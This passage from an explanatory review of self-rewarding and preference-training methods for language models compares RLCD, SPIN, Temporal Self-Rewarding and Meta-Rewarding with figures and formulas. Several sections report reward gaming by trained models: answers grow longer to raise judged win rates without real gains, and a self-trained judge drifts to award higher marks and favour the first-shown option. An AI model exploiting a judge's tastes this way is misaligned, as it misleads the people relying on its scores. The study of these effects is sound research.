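| Harmlessness | 5.62 to 3.38 | 4.71 to 4.29 |
| Helpfulness on the same prompts | 4.64 to 4.36 | 4.50 to 4.50 |
| Helpfulness on ordinary requests | 5.88 to 3.12 | 4.51 to 4.49 |
| Quality of story outlines | 5.97 to 3.03 | 4.76 to 4.24 |

RLCD has a large advantage over RLAIF in three of the four comparisons when the smaller model produces the pairs, and almost none when the larger one does. GPT-4, which judged 1,000 examples for each comparison, even preferred RLAIF's story outlines 64% of the time with the larger model's pairs.

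The smaller model was a very poor judge of harm. A reward model trained on its harmlessness labels agreed with human preferences only 35.6% of the time. Random errors would lower agreement towards the 50% expected from guessing, but not below it, so the judge must have consistently favoured the wrong responses. Bai and colleagues had found that models needed well over 10 billion parameters, and worked examples in the prompt, to judge harmlessness better than chance. The judge's prompt in the main RLCD experiments had no worked examples.

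Another experiment helps separate the effect of the responses from that of the labels. Yang and colleagues kept the responses to the opposed prompts but had the judge pick the winners. For harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels to the one trained on the judge's labels 86% of the time with the 7B model and 55% with the 30B model.

The same judge labelled the relabelled pairs and the ordinary RLAIF pairs, but the model wrote the responses differently. Yang and colleagues compared both methods with RLCD, but not with each other. With the 7B model, ordinary RLAIF won 15% of the harmlessness comparisons against RLCD, and the relabelled version won 14%. With the 30B model, the figures were 40% and 45% for harmlessness, 52% and 53% for helpfulness, and 64% for both on story outlines. Making the responses more different therefore seems to have helped very little when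 a judge still picked the winners. Most of RLCD's early advantage probably came from not using a bad judge, so the case against sampling twice from one prompt is weaker than the headline results suggest.

### Learning from two weak responses

Cancellation can also protect a model when two weak responses share faults that the policy doesn't have, because DPO doesn't reward the policy for learning those faults. This is the basis of the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that training on the quality difference between two responses can improve a model that is already better than both.

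Geng and colleagues removed the stronger models' responses from UltraFeedback, so that even the chosen responses came from models weaker than the one being trained, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training it to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas training it with DPO on the pairs raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on the full training recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. GPT-4o had labelled the original preference pairs, whose responses came from models of up to 72 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, but took every chosen response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4,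 compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu data. Pairs from two small Llama models raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.0% to 81.5%, although the better of those two models scored only 75.7%.

Their theory uses a much simpler model, a classifier with a weight vector θ. A student starts with the vector θ₀ and learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher θ_c to those of a worse one θ_r. With all the vectors scaled to length one, the average update points along θ_c − θ_r. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles between each vector and the true one, so that a higher value means a more accurate classifier. Training helps at first if

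$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

where e₀, e_c and e_r are the parts of the three vectors that point away from the truth. The left side is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers. The right side is large when the better teacher makes more of the student's own kind of error than the worse teacher does.

For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the left side is about 0.096. Training becomes harmful once e_c − e_r extends more than about 0.2 in the direction of the student's error. Randomly chosen teachers rarely exceed this limit when the vectors have many dimensions, because their errors are nearly perpendicular to the student's. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs in this example improve the student.

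A self-rewarding model can't rely on this result, because both responses come from the student itself and their errors are not random. If both have the same amount of the student's error, e_c − e_r is zero in that direction and the error cancels, but if the chosen responses have more of it, training strengthens it. The theorem therefore supports learning from two weak outside models more than learning from two of the student's own samples.

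The quality gap between the responses also has to be large enough. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made the trained model worse. In these, responses from a 72-billion-parameter model were preferred to those from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models. Both responses were much better than those of the model being trained, and the probabilities of both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was discouraging good behaviour that the two responses shared.

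Researchers disagree about how good the chosen response needs to be. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that its quality limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the rejected response worse helps little once there is enough contrast between the two. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen response helped little once it was as good as the policy's own responses. In self-rewarding training, the chosen response is the best of a few samples from the policy, so its quality stays close to the policy's own. If Pan and colleagues are right, this limits how much the model can improve in each round.

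### Shortcuts from two fixed models

Taking every chosen response from one model and every rejected response from another creates a new problem. Shared features cancel, but every consistent difference between the models becomes part of the signal, including differences that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how far a single irrelevant feature, such as bold text, can predict the label. If the feature appears in a share p_c of the chosen model's responses and p_r of the rejected model's, the accuracy of a guess based on that feature alone is

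$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

If one model uses bold text in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, bold text predicts the winner 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this.

Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on responses from many models, labelled by a judge, and its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. When they kept the prompts but used fixed pairs of models, with the larger model's response always chosen, the average change was −0.14. During training, the policies got better at ranking the chosen response above the rejected one on the fixed-pair data than on the original data, but this didn't carry over to the benchmarks. In two of the fixed-pair datasets, a simple classifier that saw only formatting could separate chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems,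 scoring 83% on one and 100% on the other, where chance is 50%.

The researchers didn't retrain without the formatting differences, so they haven't shown that those differences caused the poor results. They did test the broader explanation by drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge. The average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points for a small Gemma model and from 0.55 to 1.45 for a small Qwen model, but a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model didn't benefit. All the gains remained well below those from the original data.

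Other results are more favourable to fixed pairs. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing two responses from a pool written by 30 models, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu model that Geng and colleagues had used. The table gives the change in percentage points, and the average for DPO covers four benchmarks.

| How the pair was chosen | DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
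|---|---|---|
| Two responses at random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Two responses predicted to be strong (double Thompson sampling) | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| The best and worst of all 30, according to a judge | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| A large predicted gap (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Always Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Pairing two strong responses was worse than choosing at random, which fits the evidence on near-equal pairs. The fixed Qwen pair gave the largest DPO gain, though much of that gain came from AlpacaEval. It was by far the worst for training a reward model, and it also did much worse with two other preference-training algorithms. Melikidze and colleagues blame the lack of variety in the data, as Curci and colleagues do.

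The two studies still disagree about DPO. The fixed pair raised Tülu's scores on mathematics and instruction following by about five points each, so AlpacaEval can't account for the whole difference. The studies trained different models with different versions of the DPO loss, and neither shows which of these matters.

Sampling both responses from one policy with one prompt avoids this shortcut. Both responses then have the same chance of containing bold text, so bold text predicts the winner only if the judge tends to pick responses that contain it. RLCD is more exposed because its two prompts act much like two fixed models. Any feature that becomes more common when the prompt asks for a harmful response, such as exclamation marks, can predict the label.

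### Which rejected responses teach the most?

If the contrast between responses matters, a model's own failures may make poor rejected responses. Cai and colleagues tested this with Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Every chosen response was a working program by GPT-4o, and every rejected one was a program that failed at least one test. Only the source of the failed programs varied. At every size, a model performed better after training when the failed programs came from smaller models than when they were its own. The same was true in mathematics.

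For the 14-billion-parameter student, the researchers gradually replaced failed programs from a model of the student's size with failed programs from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The share of programs that worked rose from 59.73% to 63.28%. The researchers suggest that a model's own failures are often near misses that share most of their features with the correct program, which leaves little to contrast.

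The smaller models' failures also differ in other ways, so Cai and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They drew eight failures per problem from one model and selected among them by their probability under the student's reference model. The improbable and probable selections passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. With failures from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the student reached 63.14% when the rejected programs were improbable and 61.88% when they were probable. This suggests that rejected responses are more useful when the student would be unlikely to write them, but such responses are scarce when the student generates all the rejected responses.

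Part of the benefit didn't depend on contrasting a mistake with its correction. With the failed programs attached to the wrong problems, the 7-billion-parameter student still scored 1.28 points higher than with meaningless text of the same length. Shuffling the tokens of those misplaced programs still left some benefit at every student size.

These students learned from GPT-4o's correct programs, which a self-rewarding model doesn't have. In the closest test without a stronger model, Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter version. Its average score rose by only 0.4 points, from 63.9 to 64.3, while training on the reversed preference lowered it to 63.2. A weaker model can therefore supply a contrast that the policy's own samples lack.

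## Why do the gains fade after a few rounds?

Yuan and colleagues' third round of self-rewarding training raised the win rate by only about half as much as each of the first two. One possible reason is that the preference pairs get worse as the model improves. Each rejected response is the lowest-scoring sample from the improved model, so it may be nearly as good as the chosen one and leave the model little to learn.

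### How the two responses converge

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* measures this convergence. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 instruction examples and 1,871 judging examples whose evaluations GPT-4o wrote, then ran four rounds of self-rewarding training. An outside model, GPT-4o mini, scored the chosen and rejected responses from every round, because the policy's own scoring changes as it trains. The average gap between chosen and rejected scores shrank by a factor of nine from the first round to the fourth.

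The researchers also compared the model's last-layer representations of the two responses. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, rose quickly over the same rounds. They attribute this to a loss of variety, since earlier studies had found that reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less diverse. If they are right, the problem reinforces itself, because similar responses make poor pairs, which in turn make it harder to produce better ones.

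### The bound on the gradient

The paper supports this account with a theorem about the part of the DPO gradient that raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. If h_c and h_r are the representations of the two responses, then

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big\| \;\le\; C\,\lVert h_c - h_r\rVert$$

The proof treats each response's gradient as a smooth function of its representation. Such a function can change between two points by at most C times the distance between the points, where C is its steepest slope along the line joining them. The researchers conclude that as the representations converge, the gradient vanishes and training collapses.

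In the extreme case this is certainly right, and it needs no theorem: if the two responses are the same text, their gradients cancel exactly. For responses that are merely similar, the argument has several gaps:

- The proof assumes a one-to-one mapping between responses and points in a continuous space, and converts probabilities from one to the other as if text were continuous. It also treats the mapping as fixed, although training changes the network that computes it.
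- C is finite for each pair but can differ between pairs and rounds. If the distance halves while C doubles, the bound stays where it was.
- The bound uses distance, whereas the experiment measured cosine similarity. Two vectors can point the same way and still be far apart if their lengths differ.

Even a valid upper bound on the gradient must approach zero to prove that the gradient vanishes. The bound could fall from 10 to 2 while the gradient stays at 1. Learning can continue even when gradients are small. Most language-model training uses optimisers such as Adam, which divide their steps by the recent size of the gradients, so shrinking all the gradients equally has little effect. Small differences can also add up when they point the same way, as in Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings.

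The baseline's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as grader, rose in each of four rounds, from 5.96% to 10.99%, 15.71%, 17.08% and 19.69%. That doesn't look like a collapse. The fourth round, where the score gap was smallest, added more than the third. In the same paper, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gained more in its last two rounds than in its second. Progress slowed for some models but did not stop within four rounds.

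Convergence between the chosen and rejected responses could also do harm even if the gradient doesn't shrink. Razin and colleagues found that training can lower the chosen response's own probability, and this is most likely when the two responses have similar representations. The model would then keep changing, but not towards the chosen response.

### Lost variety or something else?

A falling score gap has more than one possible cause. Suppose the judge picks the best and worst of seven responses, and both its scores and the outside scores follow a normal distribution. The expected gap in outside scores is then

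$$\text{gap} \approx 2.7\,\rho\,s$$

where s is the standard deviation of the outside scores among responses to one prompt, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the outside ones. A ninefold fall could mean that the responses vary one-ninth as much in quality. It could also mean that their variation hasn't changed but the judge has become much worse at ranking them. If s and ρ each fell to a third of their starting values, the gap would shrink just as much.

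The scoring scale can also hide differences in quality. If nearly all responses earn 4 or 5 points out of five, the scores of two responses will usually differ by at most one point, even when an expert would see a large difference between them. The researchers note that an improved model's responses tend to get consistently high scores.

The rise in similarity suggests that the responses have lost variety, because a coarse scoring scale can't affect their representations. But a weaker judge might also raise the similarity, by picking two ordinary responses instead of two unusual ones. An experimenter could separate these causes by having an outside judge score every sampled response on a finer scale, then tracking the average and spread of those scores and how well they agree with the policy's own.

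One of the paper's experiments replaced the policy's judgements with those of Auto-J, a separate 13-billion-parameter judge model. After four rounds, ordinary self-rewarding reached a win rate of 28.94% instead of 19.69%, which suggests that poor judging had held it back. But the length-controlled win rates were almost the same, at 19.59% and 19.92%, so much of the improvement may have come from longer answers.

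The gains may also fade because the model has reached the limit of what it can do. Its responses would then be equally good because it couldn't produce much better ones. Changing the source of the rejected responses tests this, since it makes them differ more from the chosen responses without giving the model new knowledge.

### Taking rejected responses from the past

The repair proposed in the same paper draws on an older and a newer version of the model. Write M₀ for the model after supervised fine-tuning and M for the current one. Each round then has five steps:

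1. M and M₀ each write seven responses to every prompt, and M scores all 14.
2. M's highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one. The rejected one is the lowest-scoring response from M₀, unless M has written one that scores as low or lower.
3. DPO trains M on these pairs, which produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more responses, and M scores them. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen response, it takes its place. The rejected response stays the same.
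5. DPO trains M again, from the state it was in at the start of the round, on the updated pairs. The result is the next round's model, and the future model is discarded.

Suppose M's seven responses to a prompt score between 4 and 4.5. An ordinary pair, made from the best and worst of these, would have a gap of half a point. If the pair instead used the future model's best response, scoring 5, and M₀'s worst, scoring 2, the gap would be three points.

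The older model can't help in the first round, because M and M₀ are then identical and the first two steps only sample 14 responses instead of seven. The future model contributes less in later rounds, because its response replaces M's only if it scores strictly higher, which is impossible once M's response earns the full five points.

### What the repair achieved

Each round of the full method includes two DPO runs, so the researchers compared two of its rounds with four ordinary ones. They also tested a version that used M₀ but no future model, which needs only one DPO run per round. Arranging the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates for Llama 3.1 8B by the number of DPO runs makes the three comparable:

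| DPO runs | Self-rewarding | With M₀ only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.96% | 5.96% | 5.96% |
| 1 | 10.99% | 11.61% | Not reported |
| 2 | 15.71% | 19.69% | 19.07% |
| 3 | 17.08% | 27.20% | Not reported |
| 4 | 19.69% | 29.06% | 29.44% |

The full method finished almost ten points ahead of ordinary self-rewarding. With length control the lead was eight points, 27.94% against 19.92%, so longer answers explain only a small part of it. This is good evidence that the baseline had not reached the model's limit, because the same model scored much higher with different rejected responses.

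Nearly all the benefit came from M₀. After the same number of DPO runs, the version without a future model scored within a point of the full method, although the full method led by about two points after four runs when length was controlled. The future model seems to add about as much as another ordinary round of training.

Using M₀ postponed the slowdown but didn't prevent it. Without the future model, the fourth round added only 1.9 points, or 1.0 with length control, less than the baseline gained in its fourth round. The researchers didn't run the full method long enough to see whether it levels off too.

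The comparison matched compute only in the number of DPO runs. Two rounds of the full method generate and score 42 responses for every prompt in a batch. If the baseline sampled seven per prompt, its four rounds needed only 28 responses. The extra sampling takes little compute compared with training a large model, but it gives the judge more candidates to choose from.

Results for other models varied widely. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.4 with the full method and 21.5 with ordinary self-rewarding. For Llama 3.1 70B, the scores were much closer, at 40.1 and 38.9. A 3-billion-parameter Llama more than doubled its AlpacaEval win rate, from 3.42% to 8.20%, but the length-controlled figures were 3.37% and 3.41%, so the gain came almost entirely from longer responses.

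That last result may be another example of the shortcuts that arise when the two responses in a pair come from different models. As M moves away from M₀, more of the rejected responses come from M₀ and have its style. If M₀ writes shorter answers than M, training on these pairs rewards length regardless of content.

The full method also did slightly better on tests outside its training data. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 56.3%, compared with 55.0% for the baseline and 53.0% for M₀. According to the abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the method also helps in online reinforcement learning on mathematics. The researchers concede that the method depends on ordinary self-rewarding producing at least some improvement, since otherwise the newer models have nothing to add.

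### Human answers as the chosen response

Another way to keep the chosen and rejected responses different is to hold the chosen one constant. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) takes the chosen response from an existing dataset of good answers and the rejected response from the current model. Its method, SPIN, uses the same loss as DPO, with the previous round's model as the reference. SPIN needs no judge because it always treats the dataset's answer as the better one.

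Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on the UltraChat dataset, and reused 50,000 of that dataset's prompts and answers. Training the model further to imitate the same data no longer helped, but SPIN raised its average score on a set of public benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The improvement came from the rejected responses, which provided examples of how the model's answers still differed from those in the dataset.

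"Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models" proves that its training loss reaches its optimum only when the model's responses have the same distribution as the dataset's. The method can therefore make a model as good as the source of the dataset's answers, but does not train it to surpass that source. In the paper's experiment, the source was another model, ChatGPT, which had written the UltraChat dialogues.

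SPIN's gains also fade. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, ran it for five rounds on the same starting model and averaged its scores on ten tests. The average reached 41.14 in the third round and fell to 40.62 by the fifth. They argue that once the model's response is identical to the dataset's, the loss is the same for every policy, so training can drift anywhere.

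That holds only if the two texts match word for word. If they are separate draws from the same distribution, changing the policy to separate them lowers the loss on some pairs but raises it by at least as much on others, because the loss is convex. The current policy is then already the best one, and training should leave it unchanged. With one pair per prompt, though, a model can memorise which draw was labelled as chosen, and this could cause the drift.

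The individual scores suggest that SPIN hadn't run out of training signal, because the model was still changing a lot, partly for the worse. Over the last two rounds, accuracy on MMLU fell from 57.74% to 53.59%, while the score on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit formatting instructions, rose from 14.46% to 22.88%.

Wang and colleagues add a third response from the initial model. With y_d for the dataset's answer, y_t for the current model's, y₀ for the initial model's and ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), their loss from the second round onwards is

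$$\ell\big(\log \pi(y_d) - \log \pi(y_t)\big) + 0.1\,\ell\big(\log \pi(y_t) - \log \pi(y_0)\big)$$

The first term rewards the model for favouring the dataset's answer over the current model's, and the second for favouring the current model's answer over the initial one. When the current answers become as good as the dataset's, the second term still provides a training signal because they remain better than the initial answers. The method also drops the reference model, because under SPIN nearly half of the examples had a higher implicit score but a lower probability.

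The average now rose in every round and ended at 43.47. Without the initial model's responses it ended at 41.79, so they account for about 1.7 of the 2.9 points by which the new method beat SPIN. Two research groups, one using a judge and one not, have found that responses from the initial model help keep training useful for longer.

### The worst response is not the best one to reject

Sampling more responses and pairing the best with the worst widens the gap between them. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four Llama and Mistral models, using a separate reward model to score the responses. Results on AlpacaEval 2.0 fluctuated or fell as the number of samples per prompt rose from 5 to 200.

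They then picked responses by where their scores fell in each prompt's distribution. From 200 samples per prompt, they took the highest-scoring response, the lowest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained a model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results came from rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the mean, roughly the fifth worst of 200. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, pairing that rejected response with a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about three points more than pairing the highest with the lowest. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.63%.

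Training on the extreme pairs produced the lowest loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may be off-topic or broken, and a model can learn to avoid such failures without learning much about how good answers differ from ordinary ones.

Their practical rule is to use the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the latter as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, but in a normal distribution the lowest of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below. With 400 samples, the rule still reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the extreme pairs. The rejected response's exact position may therefore matter less than avoiding the extreme.

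These experiments used an outside reward model and a single pass of training, so they don't directly test repeated self-judgement. But they suggest a risk in always taking the rejected responses from M₀. As the policy improves, M₀'s worst responses fall further below the policy's own, and the contrast may eventually become too easy to teach the policy anything.

### When is a later response better?

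The repairs above use old responses as examples of worse ones. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and labels responses as better or worse according to their age. It trains one model, Qwen3-8B, both to answer prompts (as the policy) and to write a list of weighted criteria for each prompt (as the rubric generator). A small frozen judge scores the answers against these criteria, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

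The preference pairs train only the rubric generator. Each pair contains a current response, labelled as better, and one that the policy wrote 20 to 100 training steps earlier. A rubric earns a higher reward the more it leads the judge to score the current response above the older one. Training switches between the two roles every 50 steps.

On 12 benchmarks, the resulting policy averaged 69.3%, compared with 67.5% for a policy trained with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B. Two coding benchmarks account for the whole difference. On AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended answers, it scored lower, 42.2% against 45.9%. Changing the age gap to 5–20 or 100–300 steps gave averages of 68.6% and 68.9%. Two methods that ignore age when building pairs both averaged 68.6%, so using age as the label helps only slightly, if at all.

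A policy can improve on average while many of its later responses are worse than earlier ones. If quality is normally distributed with the same spread at both times, a random later response beats a random earlier one only 56% of the time when the average has risen by a fifth of a standard deviation, and 76% of the time when it has risen by a full standard deviation. Labels that assume the later response is better are therefore very noisy when the two versions are close together in training. Li and colleagues had a related problem with one version of their rubric prompt. Late in training, the number of criteria per rubric jumped from about seven to more than eleven, which they link to pairs that had become hard to tell apart.

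Unlike noise of this kind, a consistent drift does not average out over many pairs. The method doesn't check whether the later response is better, so it rewards a rubric for picking out anything that has become more common. If answers have been getting longer, a criterion that favours thorough detail will separate new answers from old ones. The policy then gets higher scores for length and writes even longer answers.

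Labelling the later model's response as the better one is safer when independent tests show improvement on the same kind of prompt, and when the two versions are far enough apart for that improvement to outweigh the variation between single responses. An overall benchmark score isn't enough. Yuan and colleagues' model got better at following general instructions but slightly worse at mathematical word problems, where preferring the later response would have rewarded the wrong answer slightly more often than the right one.

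*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* rejects a response from M₀ only if the current model scores it lower than its own response, so age alone doesn't decide the label. This protects against obvious mislabelling, but the current model may score its own responses higher because they resemble what it now tends to generate.

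## Which tastes of the judge does training amplify?

A taste is a judge's consistent preference for something other than quality. Unlike random errors, it doesn't average out over many preference pairs, so each round of training can strengthen the feature the judge favours. This happens only if the two responses in a pair differ in that feature. In self-rewarding training, the same model writes both responses, so some well-known biases of language-model judges matter much less than others.

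The formula for the quality gap between the best and worst of several responses also applies to other features, such as length. With four responses, the chosen one exceeds the rejected one by an average of

$$\text{gap} \approx 2.06\,c\,s$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the feature among responses to one prompt, and c is its correlation with the judge's score.

A taste can gain influence even if the judge never changes. Suppose differences in quality give the scores a standard deviation of one point, and differences in length, independent of quality, contribute a standard deviation of half a point. The correlation between score and length is 0.45, and chosen responses are on average 0.9 standard deviations longer than rejected ones. If later responses vary half as much in quality but the same amount in length, the correlation rises to 0.71 and the average length gap to 1.5 standard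 deviations.

### Longer answers

The average length of AlpacaEval answers from Yuan and colleagues' models rose 42% in the first self-rewarding round, from 1,092 for M1 to 1,552 for M2, and 64% in the second, to 2,552 for M3. These lengths are probably in characters, as is usual for that benchmark. The scoring prompt may have encouraged the growth, because two of its points reward coverage and comprehensiveness, while only the fifth mentions superfluous material. But a model that learns to answer more thoroughly also writes more, so the growth alone doesn't prove that the judge preferred longer answers.

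In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 has a taste for longer answers. They sampled 100 answers from a small Vicuna model to each of three creative writing prompts, such as one for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and had GPT-4 compare answers to the same prompt. When the difference in length was large enough, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. The researchers used only creative prompts, partly because answers to other kinds of prompt varied too little in length. A taste for length may therefore have less effect on short factual questions.

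The longer blog posts might simply have been better. Saito and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4's choices with people's in Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, and measured the bias as

$$P(\text{judge wrong} \mid \text{people chose the shorter}) - P(\text{judge wrong} \mid \text{people chose the longer})$$

The result was 0.33 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for GPT-3.5, where zero would mean that length made no difference to the error rate. However, people in this dataset also tended to prefer longer responses, so a judge that can't tell which of two responses is better would make the fewest mistakes by guessing the longer one. Such guesses also raise the measure, and a policy trained on them would still learn to write longer responses.

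Newer judges don't all prefer longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models did, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o marked down answers padded with filler, yet still preferred complete answers to truncated ones. Whether a self-rewarding model's answers get longer may therefore depend on the model.

### Choosing the shorter of two good answers

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, describes a version of the self-rewarding loop that counters length when it builds the pairs. In each round, the model writes seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and scores every response 11 times. A parameter ρ then sets how close two average scores must be to count as nearly equal. If the best and worst scores are S_max and S_min, the top tier contains every response that scores at least

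$$S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$$

and the bottom tier every response within the same distance of S_min. The chosen response is the shortest in the top tier and the rejected one is the longest in the bottom tier. Here is an invented example with four responses and ρ at 0.4:

| Score | Characters | Pair by score alone | Pair with length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 2,600 | Chosen | None |
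| 4.5 | 1,700 | None | Chosen |
| 3.6 | 2,900 | None | Rejected |
| 3.0 | 1,200 | Rejected | None |

When pairs are selected by score alone, the chosen response is 1,400 characters longer than the rejected one. With length control, it is 1,200 characters shorter than the rejected one, but the gap in scores falls from 1.9 points to 0.9, so the two responses differ less in quality. Length control also actively favours short responses within each tier.

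The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples, then ran four rounds of training. Their full method, Meta-Rewarding, also trains the model to judge. The table compares it with self-rewarding training without this step, using length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and average response lengths in characters.

| Round | Self-rewarding: win rate | Self-rewarding: length | Meta-Rewarding: win rate | Meta-Rewarding: length |
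|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.47% | 1,943 | 25.47% | 1,943 |
| 1 | 26.93% | 1,983 | 27.85% | 1,949 |
| 2 | 30.38% | 1,940 | 32.66% | 2,001 |
| 3 | 34.87% | 1,967 | 35.45% | 2,064 |
| 4 | 35.49% | 2,005 | 39.44% | 2,003 |

Lengths barely changed, and the researchers credit the length control. But an appendix shows that the self-rewarding runs set ρ to zero for the first three rounds, which turns the tier rule off. The only remaining control on length was a first-round filter that dropped pairs whose chosen response exceeded 2,500 characters. So self-rewarding training doesn't always make answers much longer, as it did for Yuan and colleagues. The starting model may explain the difference, because Llama 3 8B Instruct had already had preference training and its answers were nearly twice as long as M1's.

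Better evidence comes from the fourth round, which the researchers repeated with different values of ρ. These are the results for self-rewarding training:

| Model | Length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 3 | 1,967 | 34.59% | 34.87% |
| Round 4, no length control | 2,063 | 36.11% | 34.68% |
| Round 4, ρ = 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.37% | 35.49% |
| Round 4, ρ = 0.3 | 1,806 | 31.95% | 35.83% |

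Without length control, the extra round made answers 5% longer and raised the ordinary win rate but not the length-controlled rate, so the apparent gain came from length. For Meta-Rewarding, one round without length control lengthened answers by 7%, from 2,064 to 2,212 characters, and it took a ρ of 0.4 to bring them down to 2,003. These effects are small next to the growth that Yuan and colleagues saw, and the length-controlled win rates for self-rewarding differ by little more than a point.

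### A judge that learned to give high marks

Meta-Rewarding trains the judge using a third role, the meta-judge, played by the same model. For each prompt, a program selects the response whose 11 scores vary most. The meta-judge reads the written judgements of that response two at a time and picks the one that applies the scoring criteria more accurately. After many comparisons, the judgements with the highest and lowest Elo ratings form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model to judge more like the higher-rated one.

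Two judgements of the same response usually differ in score, so a preference for high scores can determine which one the meta-judge chooses. In the first round, the meta-judge chose the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98% of the time. Over two rounds, the judge's average score for a fixed set of responses rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, an increase that better answers can't explain because the responses were the same.

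An equal rise in every score would do no harm, but scores are capped at five, so good and very good responses end up with similar scores. The judge could still distinguish some of them by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its prompt describes a scale of whole points.

Meta-Rewarding trained the judge only in the first two rounds. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 63.2% at the start to 66.6% after the second round, then fell to 63.0% by the fourth. The Meta-Rewarding policy still finished four points ahead of the self-rewarding one on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard it led by only 1.8 points (29.1 to 27.3), and each score has a margin of error of about two points. Training the judge this way looks promising, but the case for it is far from settled because GPT-4 graded the answers on both benchmarks.

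### The order of the answers

If the order of the responses is random, the policy can't learn a habit from a judge's preference for the first or second one, because position is part of the judge's prompt and not of the response. Researchers still usually correct for this preference by running each comparison in both orders. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), for example, a Gemma model writes eight responses to a prompt and compares all 28 pairs in both orders, which takes 56 judgements.

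Swapping the order of the options corrects the labels but doesn't remove the model's position bias. Meta-Rewarding compared every pair of judgements in both orders and gave more weight to wins in the less favoured position, but the share of comparisons won by the judgement shown first still rose from 44% to 68% after one round. When the two judgements awarded the same score, it rose from 48% to 88%. None of the training pairs contained a comparison of two judgements, so the growing bias was a side effect of other training. According to the paper, the bias held back improvement in the third round.

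### Why self-preference might not matter

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. If the judge wrote both responses in a pair and adds the same bonus to each, the bonus cancels, as a shared fault does. Saito and colleagues therefore consider self-preference a problem for benchmarks, where a judge compares its own output with other models', but not much of one for RLAIF. It could still matter in loops that mix sources, such as those that compare the current model's responses with an older version's.

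The argument fails if the bonus depends on something that varies among the model's own responses. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that the cause is familiarity. They measure it by perplexity, which for a response of n tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

where p_i is the probability that the judge gives to token i. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2, and if every token had a probability of one quarter, it would be 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

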